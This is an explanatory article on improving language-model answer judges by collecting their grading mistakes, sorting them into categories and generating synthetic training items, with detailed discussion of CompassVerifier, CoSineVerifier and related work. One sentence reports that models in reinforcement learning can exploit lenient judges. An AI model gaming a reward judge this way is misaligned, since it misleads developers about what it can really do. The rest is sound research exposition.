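# Training automatic judges on synthetic problems written from their past grading mistakes

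## How automatic judges work and why their mistakes become training material

An automatic judge is a language model, the kind of text-producing program behind chatbots, that decides whether an answer to a question is correct. Many papers call it a "verifier". Developers test each new language model on long lists of questions and often train it further on its own graded answers. This requires millions of grading decisions, more than any team of people could make.

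Automatic judges tend to make the same kinds of grading mistakes repeatedly, so developers can use those mistakes to improve them. They can collect the mistakes, sort them by kind, have another language model write new practice material for each kind, and retrain the judge on it.

### What a judge reads and what it returns

A judge reads a question, a reference answer and a response, usually written by another model, and gives a verdict on the response. The reference answer comes from whoever compiled the question, and the judge is instructed to treat it as correct. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a function with two values, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that break off midway, loop or refuse to answer, and for defective questions or reference answers.

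A judge of this type checks only the final answer. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls this outcome verification, in contrast to process verification, which scores a solution step by step. A response with faulty algebra therefore passes if its final number is correct.

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides grading into two steps, written as E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a). The function ε extracts the final answer from the response r to question q, and ψ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference answer a. Either step can fail. Extraction can fail because models that reason at length include many intermediate results and sometimes overturn an earlier conclusion, so the last number in the text may not be the answer.

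An example from Liu and colleagues shows why the comparison is harder than it looks. The question defines f(x) = √x and g(x) = x², and asks for f(g(f(g(f(8))))). The reference answer is 2√2. The response starts from f(8) = √8, alternately squares and takes the root, and ends on √8. A program that compares the two answers as strings rejects the response. But √8 = √(4 × 2) = 2√2, so the response is right.

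Better rules would fix this case, since algebra software can test whether two expressions are equal. Rules fail sooner with ordinary language, because somebody has to foresee every pair of equivalent answers and write a rule for it. Chen and colleagues give the pair "one hundred" and "100", and V and colleagues give "2 hours" and "120 minutes". Equality is also not always the right test. If the question had asked for the simplest form, √8 would be incorrect under the grading patterns that Liu and colleagues list, although the two numbers are still equal. So the comparison depends on the question as well as the two answers, but the formula above, read strictly, leaves out the question.

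### Two kinds of error and two uses

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right responses it rejects. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right responses, and language-model judges mostly by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. One exception to the pattern is AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

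In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. The checker's false-negative rate, the share of all correct responses that it rejects, could be much lower, because the 38.5% figure doesn't count the many correct responses it accepted.

Some apparent judge errors are really errors in the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. A judge that follows its instructions perfectly will carry such an error into its grades.

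One use of judges is to score benchmarks, where a model's score is the share of its responses that the judge accepts. Suppose the language-model judge just described accepts 83.8% of right responses and 33.6% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly would then score 0.70 × 0.838 + 0.30 × 0.336, or about 69%. A model that answers 90% correctly would score about 79%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 10, and the weaker model's score is close to correct only because the wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted responses nearly cancel out.

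The other use is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training encourages the ones that earn higher rewards. In a common version, the model writes several responses to the same question, the judge gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The judge's mistakes therefore affect what the model learns, and some do more harm than others. *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a 2025 study of verifiers in mathematical reasoning, found that language-model judges were more accurate than rules on fixed test sets but easier for a model in training to exploit.

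### Why ordinary data teach little about rare mistakes

Training a judge on more graded responses is an inefficient way to improve it, because most responses are easy to grade. If a response is "B" and the reference answer is also "B", the current judge already gets it right. Training changes a model mainly through the examples it gets wrong or is unsure about, so another hundred thousand easy cases would use computing time but barely change the judge.

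Feng and colleagues show how small the useful share of graded responses is. They gathered 1.14 million responses and had three language models grade each one three times. The nine verdicts were not unanimous in 63,374 cases, under 6% of the total. The researchers sorted these disputed cases into 15 types, and the five most common made up about 85%. The rarest type, in which the response repeats itself so much that any valid answer is lost, accounted for 0.013%, or about eight cases. A random sample of 100,000 responses from the original pool would contain, on average, fewer than one of these.

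The count covers disputed cases, which are not quite the same as mistakes. It misses every case where all nine verdicts agree and are wrong. At the same rate, collecting a hundred disputed cases of the rarest type would take roughly 14 million responses, each with nine verdicts. Having a language model write the hundred cases takes far less computation.

### The method in five steps

Each training item consists of a question, a reference answer, a response, and a reference verdict, which is the verdict the judge is trained to give. New items might be written, for example, after a judge wrongly accepts the response "−2 < x < 2" when the reference answer is "−2 ≤ x ≤ 2".

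1. **Collect mistakes.** Developers run the judge on real responses and look for wrong verdicts, with people or stronger models as the standard of comparison. The badly graded interval becomes a seed mistake, a real case that they will later show to the model that writes new items.
2. **Categorise them.** They group seed mistakes that seem to share a cause and name each group. Here the error category might be "ignores whether an interval includes its endpoints".
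3. **Write items.** A second language model, the generator, receives the category and some seed mistakes and invents new cases. It might ask for which real x the expression √(9 − x²) has a real value, give [−3, 3] as the reference answer and (−3, 3) as the response, and set the reference verdict to "incorrect".
4. **Select and check.** Developers often keep only the items on which the current judge disagrees with the reference verdict, since the others have little to teach it. They also check that each item is well formed and correctly labelled, and that it really tests the category it was written for.
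5. **Retrain and test.** The judge trains on the surviving items, usually mixed with real ones. The test that counts uses real responses that played no part in the earlier steps.

A generator could skip the second step and work directly from each seed mistake, but Yuan and Qian (2026) argue in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* that this easily produces near-duplicates, because the generator changes the wording but keeps the names, structure and line of reasoning. A category describes what went wrong without the particulars, so the generator is free to vary everything else.

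One of the method's two main risks is wrong labels. The generator is a language model, and the mistakes most worth targeting are in cases where language models disagree about the verdict. If the generator marks a correct response as incorrect, retraining can teach the judge to reject correct responses that it used to accept. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) notes more generally that synthetic data can carry the errors of the model that produced it, and that training can spread or amplify those errors.

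The other risk is that the judge picks up a bias from the generator, which can happen even when every label is right. For example, if the generator's wrong responses were always shorter than its right ones, the judge could learn to grade by length. It would then do well on synthetic items but no better than before on real responses.

### How the idea reached judges

Researchers were turning models' mistakes into new training data before they applied the method to judges. In *LLM2LLM* (2024), Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues used it on models that answer questions or classify text. They trained a "student" model on a small set of examples, tested it on those same examples, and passed the ones it still got wrong to a "teacher" model. The teacher wrote new examples that tested the same ideas in different words, the student trained on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeated. They reasoned, as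 now applies to judges too, that the student already solves most of the simple examples, so adding more of them helps little.

With only 74 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary training brought the student to 0.99% accuracy. Adding 391 generated examples raised that to 19.56%. With all 7,473 original examples, the technique raised accuracy from 36.01% to 41.24%, a much smaller gain, so it helped most where real data were scarce. This is encouraging for judges because examples of rare grading mistakes are also scarce, though grading is a different task from solving mathematics problems.

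Lee and colleagues also ran into wrong labels. Some of the teacher's examples contained logical errors, which could have spread to any further examples written from them. They therefore had the teacher work only from original examples. Accuracy fell when they also let it work from its own output.

*LLM2LLM* generated new training examples from one mistake at a time. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) added a step for text classifiers, programs that sort texts into fixed classes. It used two language models in a loop to write a precise, plain-language description of the texts that a classifier systematically got wrong. These descriptions then guided the writing of new training examples. They are close to the error categories that developers now use for judges.

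Researchers applied the idea to judges in stages during 2025. In April, Chen and colleagues trained judges on graded responses from 15 models and added synthetic variants to the set. For instance, they generated three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer, and used more than a thousand patterns to rephrase the sentences that announce a final answer. They could list these variations without knowing where any particular judge went wrong.

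A month later Xu and colleagues did start from observed mistakes, those of a rule-based checker. They had two language models re-examine the responses it had rejected, and counted a false negative only where both models judged the response correct. A manual review of 200 such cases found one error. They then had a language model write more correct answers that the checker might reject, such as the same value in a different notation, and had language models label these again before use. They used these real and invented failures of the checker, rather than the judge's own mistakes, to train a small judge that gives a second opinion whenever the checker rejects a response.

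The remaining step was to aim new items at the mistakes of language-model judges themselves. Liu and colleagues did this in August 2025, and Feng and colleagues in December. The approach has since spread beyond comparing final answers. In *SAFE* (2026), the judge checks individual steps of reasoning that draws on several pieces of evidence. Its first training set contained synthetic examples with deliberately inserted errors. Adding hard cases found by analysing failures improved results by 2.9 percentage points on average, and by 4.2 on the most difficult benchmark. The judge trained with these cases also had more examples to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from targeting failures and how much from the extra data.

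## Finding and classifying a judge's mistakes

Nobody can check a million verdicts by hand, so developers need an easier way to guess which ones are wrong. CompassVerifier and CoSineVerifier both had several language models grade every response, then set aside the cases where the models agreed. CompassVerifier had people decide the disputed cases, while CoSineVerifier used other language models.

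### CompassVerifier: people decide the disputed cases

Liu and colleagues started with 1,325,293 responses that 53 models had given to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. In the first round of voting, three sizes of Qwen2.5 graded each response without writing out any reasoning. A rule-based checker also voted on some mathematics benchmarks. The team discarded every case with a unanimous verdict as too easy to be useful.

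In the second round, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, graded each remaining case several times, using a differently worded prompt each time and reasoning before each verdict. Cases with matching verdicts went into the training pool, and 54,420 such cases became the base of the judge's training set. The verdicts still differed on many cases. The team found no single prompt that worked on every benchmark, and for some benchmarks it added another round with tailored prompts, such as Chinese prompts for a Chinese test of factual recall.

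Before human annotation, a script removed duplicate and repetitive responses, and DeepSeek-V3 identified proofs, open-ended questions and incomplete reference answers. About 5,000 cases remained, less than 0.4% of the original responses. Annotators judged each one and recorded their reason. Most of these responses were wrong, which fits the tendency of language-model judges to accept too many answers.

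Liu and colleagues then clustered the written reasons, so that reasons resembling one another formed a category. They put the number of categories at over 20 in one place and over 30 in another, and Liu and colleagues raised the first figure to over 40 in the conference version of November 2025. The list in the preprint's appendix has 35 patterns. Each describes a situation and the verdict it calls for: "correct" in 11 patterns, "incorrect" in 17 and "invalid" in seven. Many of the first two kinds pair off as near-opposites:

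| What the case involves | Accept the response if | Reject the response if |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a number or formula | it equals the reference and the question sets no form | the question asks for the simplest form or a set format and the response ignores it |
| Several possible answers | the reference lists alternatives and the response gives one | the question asks for all of them and the response gives one |
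| A change of mind | the model corrects an early error | the model abandons a right answer |
| Several sub-questions | it answers all of them along the way, even if it never gathers them at the end | the number of final answers does not match the reference |
| Multiple choice | it picks the right option despite obvious doubt | it picks the right option but attaches unrelated option content |
| An expression that must meet conditions | it differs from the reference but meets them all | it reaches the required sum but uses a number twice |
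| Order and exact wording | it looks different but meets the format the question requires | it departs from a sequence that has to match exactly |

Some patterns have no counterpart. A response in different units is correct if the values agree after conversion. An interval with the wrong endpoints is incorrect, and so is a response that gives only program code and no result. Four of the seven "invalid" patterns concern the response, and the other three concern a defective question or reference answer.

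### CoSineVerifier: models decide them

Feng and colleagues used the largest version of CompassVerifier as one of three voters, alongside two Qwen3 models. Each model voted three times on every response, and the team kept the 63,374 disputed cases (63,714 in parts of the paper). They used the majority verdict as the label, except in the most divided cases, which they sent to a stronger model, OpenAI's o3.

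o3 was called in only when more than three of the nine verdicts differed from the rest. If every verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", only a 5–4 split meets that threshold. When two models always agree with each other and the third always disagrees, the split is 6–3, so the majority verdict stands without review, even if the third model was right.

Qwen3-32B generated a candidate error category for each disputed case, and o3 then merged these categories into 15 types. The table gives each type's published share, and multiplying a share by 63,374 gives the approximate count.

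| Category | What it covers | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation inaccuracy | the final number is wrong | 25.089% | 15,900 |
| Comparison judgment error | the response, such as a sequence, does not match the reference exactly | 19.618% | 12,433 |
| Format error | the answer breaks the required format | 16.085% | 10,194 |
| Incomplete answer | some required answers or parts are missing | 15.957% | 10,113 |
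| Precision or boundary error | wrong rounding or interval endpoints | 7.843% | 4,970 |
| Invalid query | the question or reference answer is defective | 6.007% | 3,807 |
| Incorrect simplification | not in simplest form, or wrongly simplified | 2.938% | 1,862 |
| Constraint violation | the answer ignores a stated rule | 2.166% | 1,373 |
| Missing final result | only reasoning or code | 1.836% | 1,164 |
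| Refusal or inconclusive response | no clear answer | 1.355% | 859 |
| Extraneous content | right answer mixed with unrelated wrong material | 0.677% | 429 |
| Self-correction failure | a right answer changed to a wrong one | 0.285% | 181 |
| Truncated response | the text breaks off | 0.085% | 54 |
| Garbled output | unreadable characters | 0.046% | 29 |
| Meaningless repetition | repeated text hides any answer | 0.013% | 8 |

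The five largest categories hold 84.6% of the cases. The other ten share about 9,760, and the three rarest have 91 between them. Feng and colleagues wanted to correct this imbalance with synthetic items, but they give the number of items for the rarer categories as 10,000 in the main text and 2,000 in an appendix. If they divided 10,000 items evenly among the ten categories, 3,000 would be based on those 91 real cases, including 1,000 based on just eight cases of meaningless repetition. With 2,000 items, they would still need 25 new items from each of those eight cases. Eight cases could easily share an accidental feature, such as coming from the same model, and a generator cannot distinguish that feature from the mistake itself.

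The shares also depend on which questions the team collected. KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles with invented rules, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, supplied under 2% of the responses but 18% of the disputed cases. The models disagreed on 61% of KOR-Bench responses and 49% of BIG-Bench Hard responses, against 3.2% in the general mathematics set and 0.8% in C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. One reason is that a judge can easily miss a small slip, as in Liu and colleagues' BIG-Bench Hard example, where the response sorts 17 words alphabetically but puts "octennial" before "ocean". With more puzzles in the pool, exact-match errors would probably have overtaken calculation errors as the most common type.

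The difficulty of the questions also affects a judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge, working without reference answers, that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The same judge was also much worse at catching wrong responses from stronger models. A collection of mistakes therefore applies to particular judges grading particular models, and developers may need to collect mistakes again when either changes.

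A more basic limitation of the CoSineVerifier categories is that they describe the response and hardly ever the judge. Suppose a judge rejects "120 minutes" when the reference answer is "2 hours". Nothing is wrong with the response, so none of the 15 descriptions fits well. The table therefore can't show how many disputed cases involve wrongful rejection, whereas 11 of the CompassVerifier patterns cover that mistake. The difference may come from the information available when the cases were sorted. Liu and colleagues had an annotator's written reason for each case. Feng and colleagues' sorting prompt contains the question, the two answers, and a right and a wrong verdict, but no reasoning behind either verdict. A model given this prompt can identify what is odd about the response but has to infer why a judge went wrong.

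This affects how to read the largest category. Feng and colleagues take it as evidence that judges calculate badly, and they gave their own judge a Python interpreter. Their reading is plausible, and a judge that can run code should make fewer arithmetic errors. But "the final number is wrong" also describes a case where the judge was given two plainly different numbers and accepted the response anyway.

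### Whose verdict counts as true

In CompassVerifier's human-annotated set, a mistake is a verdict that differs from a person's, while in CoSineVerifier it is mostly a verdict that differs from the majority verdict among models. The two definitions agree when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, the second definition misses the majority's mistake and counts any correct dissenting verdict as a mistake.

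In the earlier example, the response is "−2 < x < 2" and the reference answer is "−2 ≤ x ≤ 2". If all nine verdicts accept the response, there is no disagreement, and the team never sees the case. If eight accept it and one rejects it, the case enters the collection labeled "correct", and the one right verdict counts as the mistake. Training on this case teaches the judge to ignore endpoints, and a generator that receives it as a seed mistake may produce more items with the same fault.

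How often this happens depends on how far the models' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap in nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the right answer. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if their errors had been independent.

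Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, since going from five to nine raised the result by only 0.22.

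In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, about 9%. A pipeline that keeps only disagreements would miss all 29 errors. Majority labels were less reliable on the 681 disputed items. The majority was right on 720 items overall, 290 of them unanimous, so it was right on 430 of the disputed items and wrong on the other 251, or 37%.

The 37% should not be applied to CoSineVerifier, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and comparing an answer with a reference is usually more clear-cut. But a majority vote is bound to be least reliable where models disagree, and CoSineVerifier uses it to label those cases. Its three voting models are also less varied than Kohli's, since all descend from Qwen models. The nine verdicts come from running each model three times. Even with Kohli's average correlation, three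 judges amount to about 1.7 independent votes, and repeated runs of the same model probably add little.

CompassVerifier only partly avoids this problem, because people reviewed only the cases where the models' verdicts differed. If all three sizes of Qwen2.5 made the same error, it went undetected in the first round unless the rule-based checker gave a different verdict. An error that DeepSeek-V3 made under every prompt entered the training pool as a correct label. People shaped the error categories, but models labeled the 54,420 base cases.

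Neither pipeline grades a random sample of unanimous cases by hand, which could measure how many mistakes those cases hide. In CoSineVerifier's data, 1,076,672 cases had unanimous verdicts. If just 1% of those verdicts were wrong, that would be almost 10,800 mistakes, and only two of the 15 categories contain more. Someone who spent an afternoon or two grading 300 unanimous cases at random and found no errors could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1%.

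The main advantage of majority labels is scale. Feng and colleagues obtained over 12 times as many disputed cases as Liu and colleagues had people annotate. Majority labels let developers see rare kinds of trouble at all, and people could then check the few cases in the rare categories. The 272 cases in the four smallest categories would be a good place to start.

Both teams started from the mistakes of related models, because the judges they were about to train did not exist yet. Liu and colleagues trained their judges from Qwen2.5 models, the family that voted in the first round, and Feng and colleagues trained theirs from Qwen3 models close or identical to two of their voters. The mistakes probably carry over to a large extent, but a new judge may also make some that the related models don't.

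### When the question or the reference answer is at fault

About 3,800 of CoSineVerifier's disputed cases fall under "invalid query", where the fault lies mainly in the question or the reference answer. The judge is instructed to follow the reference answer, so following a wrong one is not a judging mistake. If the question makes no sense, neither "correct" nor "incorrect" is a meaningful verdict, so disagreement between the models is weak evidence about their skill.

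CoSineVerifier has no third verdict for such cases, but Feng and colleagues still trained two of their judges on the whole disputed set, apparently including these 3,800 cases with whatever label the vote had produced. CompassVerifier has a third verdict, "invalid", and three of its patterns assign it to such cases. But the grading prompts that Liu and colleagues publish define "invalid" only by faults in the response and tell the judge not to question anything else, so a judge trained on such a case has to learn to notice a defect that its instructions tell it to ignore.

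Such defects are easy to overlook. Feng and colleagues illustrate their judge's string comparison with a question that asks for an RNA sequence matching a given folding pattern. The response differs from the reference sequence, and the judge marks it incorrect. But a folding pattern specifies only which positions pair up, so many sequences can fit it, and a response that differs from the reference may still be correct.

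The true share of defective cases may well be higher than 6%, because models assigned that category. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) examined by hand 80 cases on which their judge still disagreed with the benchmark labels after they had corrected many of its errors. They attributed 53 to a wrong label, an ambiguous or incomplete reference answer, or a question with several valid answers, and the other 27 to genuine errors by the judge. The sample is small, and the proportion of defective cases should be lower in a fresh collection, where the judge's genuine errors have not yet been reduced. But as a judge improves, defective cases make up more of its apparent mistakes, so those mistakes become less suitable as seeds without a human check.

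*On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of errors by models that read images, offers some further evidence that models undercount defects, but its human and model figures are hard to compare. Three people reviewed 127 questions and by majority called 15.7% of them badly annotated or ambiguous, while two language models gave figures of 2.6% and 10.5%. The human sample deliberately included extra questions that one of the models had flagged. The models' percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 127, so they seem to come from a different set. Some of the gap is probably due to sampling. The three reviewers also agreed on only 87% to 92% of the questions, so human review is an imperfect standard too.

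Some disagreements come from a missing grading policy rather than a defect in either answer. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may be equivalent in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. Feng and colleagues tell their judge to accept answers that agree after rounding to two decimal places, whereas one of the patterns in CompassVerifier rejects a response that gives more decimal places than the reference but rounds differently. Liu and colleagues excluded numerical answers with no clear tolerance from their benchmark for this reason. A team that uses another team's collection of mistakes also adopts that team's grading policy, and labels that are correct under one policy can be wrong under another.

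### How fine the categories should be

A category such as "format error", which covers over 10,000 cases in CoSineVerifier, gives a generator very little guidance on what to write. Narrower categories give more guidance, but each contains fewer real cases. If 5,000 annotated cases were spread evenly across CompassVerifier's 35 patterns, each pattern would have about 140. The real distribution is surely uneven, but the list doesn't include frequencies.

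Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) built much more detailed lists of errors in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*. They collected a model's wrong solutions in one field at a time, such as chemical engineering, and used a second model to identify what had gone wrong in each, usually giving it the correct solution as well. This produced a list of about 250 errors per field. Each entry has a description of under 25 words, a broad keyword and some advice on how to recognise the error. A judge first picks the keywords that apply to a new solution, then checks only the entries under those keywords, and rejects the solution if any entry fits. Using keywords this way allows the list to be long without giving the judge too many entries to check.

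Judges with such a list caught more wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones, since a solution can contain a listed error and still reach the right answer. Overall accuracy rose by up to 11.6%. But the lists describe errors in solving problems, and the judge in this setting has no reference answer, so a judge that compares final answers has little use for most of the 250 entries. Each entry also rests on little evidence, because Weir and colleagues built each list from at most 640 problems, fewer than three per entry on average, and used only the wrong solutions.

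The accuracy of a collection of wrong solutions also depends on the grader. In two of their three fields, Weir and colleagues graded solutions with a language model that had access to the correct solution. If the grader wrongly rejected a solution, the next model had to explain an error that didn't exist. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment in which 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong were right, because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

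Even with a good list, assigning cases to categories is unreliable. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing AI agents on reasoning tasks, two people separately labelled 60 failed attempts using 17 error codes. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but most codes don't apply to most attempts, so even careless annotators would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, was only 0.472. A language model did about as well, with an average kappa of 0.538 against the two people. Agent failures are messier than grading mistakes, and one attempt can involve several errors, but the result still suggests that the shares in CoSineVerifier's table are rough, even though they are given to three decimal places. The smallest categories are the least reliable, since a few misfiled cases could greatly change a category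 of eight but would hardly affect one of 10,000.

Zhao and colleagues chose the size of their categories by testing them. They ran a judge on 5,000 labelled examples, grouped its errors by type of answer and type of error, and dropped any group that had only one example or reflected only the benchmark it came from. They turned each remaining group into a rule, written as program code or as guidance in the judge's prompt, rather than into training items. One group, with five examples, consisted of codes such as the genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr, which a judge must treat as different even though only the capitalization differs.

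They also tested what happens when a rule only has to fit the mistakes that inspired it. Of 186 candidate rules, 95 passed that test, but together they failed on 286 counterexamples, similar-looking cases that call for a different verdict. Only 20 of 200 candidates passed the full set of checks, which included the counterexamples and a rerun on all the labelled data, and those 20 had no recorded errors. A category drawn from mistakes alone is therefore likely to be too broad. For example, "Accept equivalent formulas" works for most questions but is wrong for one that asks for the simplest form, so a usable category needs to state its nearest exception.

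## Writing new items for one category of mistake

A training item needs more than a category name and a seed mistake, and teams differ in how much of the rest they leave to the generator. The verdict needs the most care, because the judge learns to repeat it during retraining.

### One call for the whole item

Feng and colleagues print the full prompt for o3, their generator. It gives o3 the role of an education expert whose student, representing the judge, has to check whether a model's answer agrees with the standard answer. o3 receives one exercise that the student got wrong and the name of the mistake type. It first analyses the exercise, then writes a new one that targets the same weakness and is similar in difficulty and style.

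The output has four fields: the question, the reference answer, the response, and a verdict that must be either "Correct" or "Incorrect". The generator, o3, therefore writes both the problem and its label in a single call, and the label is whatever verdict it states. The output has no field for explaining the verdict, so anyone who checks the item later has to work out why o3 chose it.

A declared label can be right even if o3 can't solve its own problem, because a judge treats the reference answer as correct. If o3 invents a chemistry question and gives a boiling point that is 20 degrees too high as the reference answer, a response that is 50 degrees too high doesn't match it, so "Incorrect" is still the right verdict. The label is wrong only when o3 misjudges whether the response matches the reference answer. o3 also has an advantage over an ordinary judge, because it can choose an error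 first and then write a response that contains it.

But judges do make mistakes about how two answers relate. When Feng and colleagues tested o3 as an ordinary judge on VerifyBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult grading cases, it was 88.7% accurate, which is about one error in nine. Its error rate on the items it writes could be lower, because it wrote both answers itself, or higher, because the prompt asks for the kind of case that confuses judges. Suppose o3 writes an item that asks on which interval x² increases, gives [0, ∞) as the reference answer and (0, ∞) as the response, and labels the response incorrect. Calculus textbooks differ on whether to include the endpoint, so many teachers would accept the response.

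The prompt leaves out the grading rules that the judge has to follow, which could also cause wrong labels. For example, the tool-using version of CoSineVerifier is instructed to accept "16" when the reference answer is "16 km". An education expert who hasn't seen this rule could reasonably mark the missing unit as an error. The "invalid query" category is even harder, because o3 has to write a defective question or reference answer and then choose between two verdicts that don't fit it.

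The other nine of the ten rarer categories describe responses that the judge should reject, such as one that breaks off or ignores a stated rule. If o3 follows the category names literally, nearly all of its items for these categories will have the verdict "Incorrect". For example, "self-correction failure" means that a model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. A judge trained only on such cases may learn to reject any response that revises its answer, including one that corrects an early mistake. The prompt has no instruction to write counterexamples, and Feng and colleagues don't report how many synthetic items have each verdict.

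### Verdicts fixed before the item exists

In CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues constrain the generator more tightly by using a two-part template for each error category. One part describes the question, including its content and format requirements. The other describes the type, location and severity of the error in the response. DeepSeek-V3 produced 34 templates and then wrote 24,294 items from them, a quarter of the judge's training set.

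Each question's subject comes from a list of 16 disciplines, which Liu and colleagues divide into 91 subfields such as topology, oceanography and petroleum refining. Pairing these subfields with 34 templates gives 3,094 combinations, or about eight items for each if the items are spread evenly. Without such a list, a generator writing 700 items from the same template could easily produce 700 similar algebra problems. The list covers only science and engineering, but 41% of the team's own benchmark is general reasoning, including word sorting and puzzles with invented rules. Templates based on mistakes in those tasks have to transfer those mistakes to a rather different setting.

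Each published error pattern ends in a verdict, so the verdict is fixed before DeepSeek-V3 makes up the question and response. There are 35 patterns and 34 templates, which suggests that they correspond almost one to one, although the paper prints only the patterns. With a template for interval endpoints, DeepSeek-V3 might choose a subfield such as optics, write a question whose answer is a range of angles, write a response that has the same two numbers but wrongly excludes one endpoint, and label the response incorrect.

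The templates can therefore help offset errors in the rest of the data. Liu and colleagues introduced them because models had labelled the base items and might have made mistakes. They say the synthetic items concentrate on borderline cases, especially ones where a person would tolerate a small flaw but an untrained judge would reject the response. This emphasis is slightly surprising, because their human-annotated cases suggested that judges accept too many responses. But they also want the judge to penalise conceptual errors in fluent responses more heavily, so the templates presumably address both excessive strictness and excessive leniency.

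Fixing the verdict in advance doesn't guarantee that it is right, because DeepSeek-V3 may write an item that doesn't fit the template. Suppose the reference answer is [0°, 41°], and DeepSeek-V3 is supposed to leave out an endpoint but writes "from 0° to 41° inclusive". The two answers now agree, so the label "incorrect" is wrong. This error is easier to catch than a wrong declared label because the template specifies what should be true of the item, so a checker can look for the missing endpoint without grading the whole response.

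### Labels that follow from how the item was made

When an item's label follows from how the item was built, the generator doesn't have to judge whether the response is correct. For example, a short program could change a reference answer of [−2, 2] to (−2, 2) and use that as the response. If the question asks for every solution, the response is incorrect because it leaves out −2 and 2. Researchers use the same idea when they insert known errors into correct mathematical proofs.

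The program does have to take the question into account. For the probability that a continuous random variable falls between −2 and 2, for example, the brackets make no difference, because each single point has probability zero. Someone therefore has to restrict each operation to suitable questions, but only once per operation, whereas every declared label needs its own check.

Several of CoSineVerifier's rarest categories seem well suited to this method. A program can make a truncated response by cutting off a real one before the answer first appears, and a repetitive response by copying a paragraph of the reasoning until the text reaches its maximum length. Under the judge's instructions, incomplete and repetitive responses count as incorrect, so the labels would be certain. The text would also come from real model output, which is probably better training material than o3's imitations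 of such responses. Feng and colleagues had 1.14 million real responses, so they could easily have produced thousands of these items.

Construction works less well when the error depends on the meaning of the question. Writing an item for "right answer mixed with unrelated wrong material" requires understanding what is relevant, and no simple program can judge that for questions in every field. Developers are therefore most likely to rely on declared labels for subtle mistakes, where a generator is also most likely to choose the wrong verdict.

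### Changing the form of an answer and keeping the verdict

Another way to construct a label is to start from an item with a known verdict and change only its form. If the change doesn't affect the meaning, the old verdict still applies.

Chen and colleagues did this for several types of question when they trained xVerify, their family of judges. In multiple-choice questions, they replaced the option letters with Arabic or Roman numerals and added or removed irrelevant options. In mathematics questions, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite both the reference answers and the final answers in models' responses. This is useful because it can put wrong answers, as well as right ones, into unfamiliar notation.

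The patterns for the sentence that announces the answer combined 20 phrasings, 18 ways to mark the answer with symbols (such as putting it in a box), and five ways to insert a separator such as a colon, giving 1,800 possible combinations. All the changes together enlarged the training set from 36,941 items to 43,204.

Even a simple change of form can make a wrong response correct. Suppose a response chooses option C, which is incorrect, and the program removes C as irrelevant. If the later options then move up a letter, the response points to the old option D, which may be the right answer. The program has to change the question, the reference answer and the response together, or leave alone any option that the response mentions.

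Liu and colleagues apply the idea to formulas. They first convert each reference answer to a standard form, and DeepSeek-V3 then writes one to three equivalents. It might turn 1/√2 into √2/2, or 3/4 into 0.75, but it is not allowed to turn 1/3 into 0.333, because that loses precision. After checks with algebra software, they had another 18,118 items across 14 scientific and engineering disciplines. They also cut part of the reasoning from long responses, for example 20%, 40% or 60%. The final answer normally comes after the reasoning, so the cut should not change the verdict.

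Xu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write synthetic training answers for TinyV, their small second-opinion judge. The model varied the typesetting code, approximated numbers or rearranged expressions. Language models then labelled each answer again, so the team didn't have to assume the generator's answers were correct.

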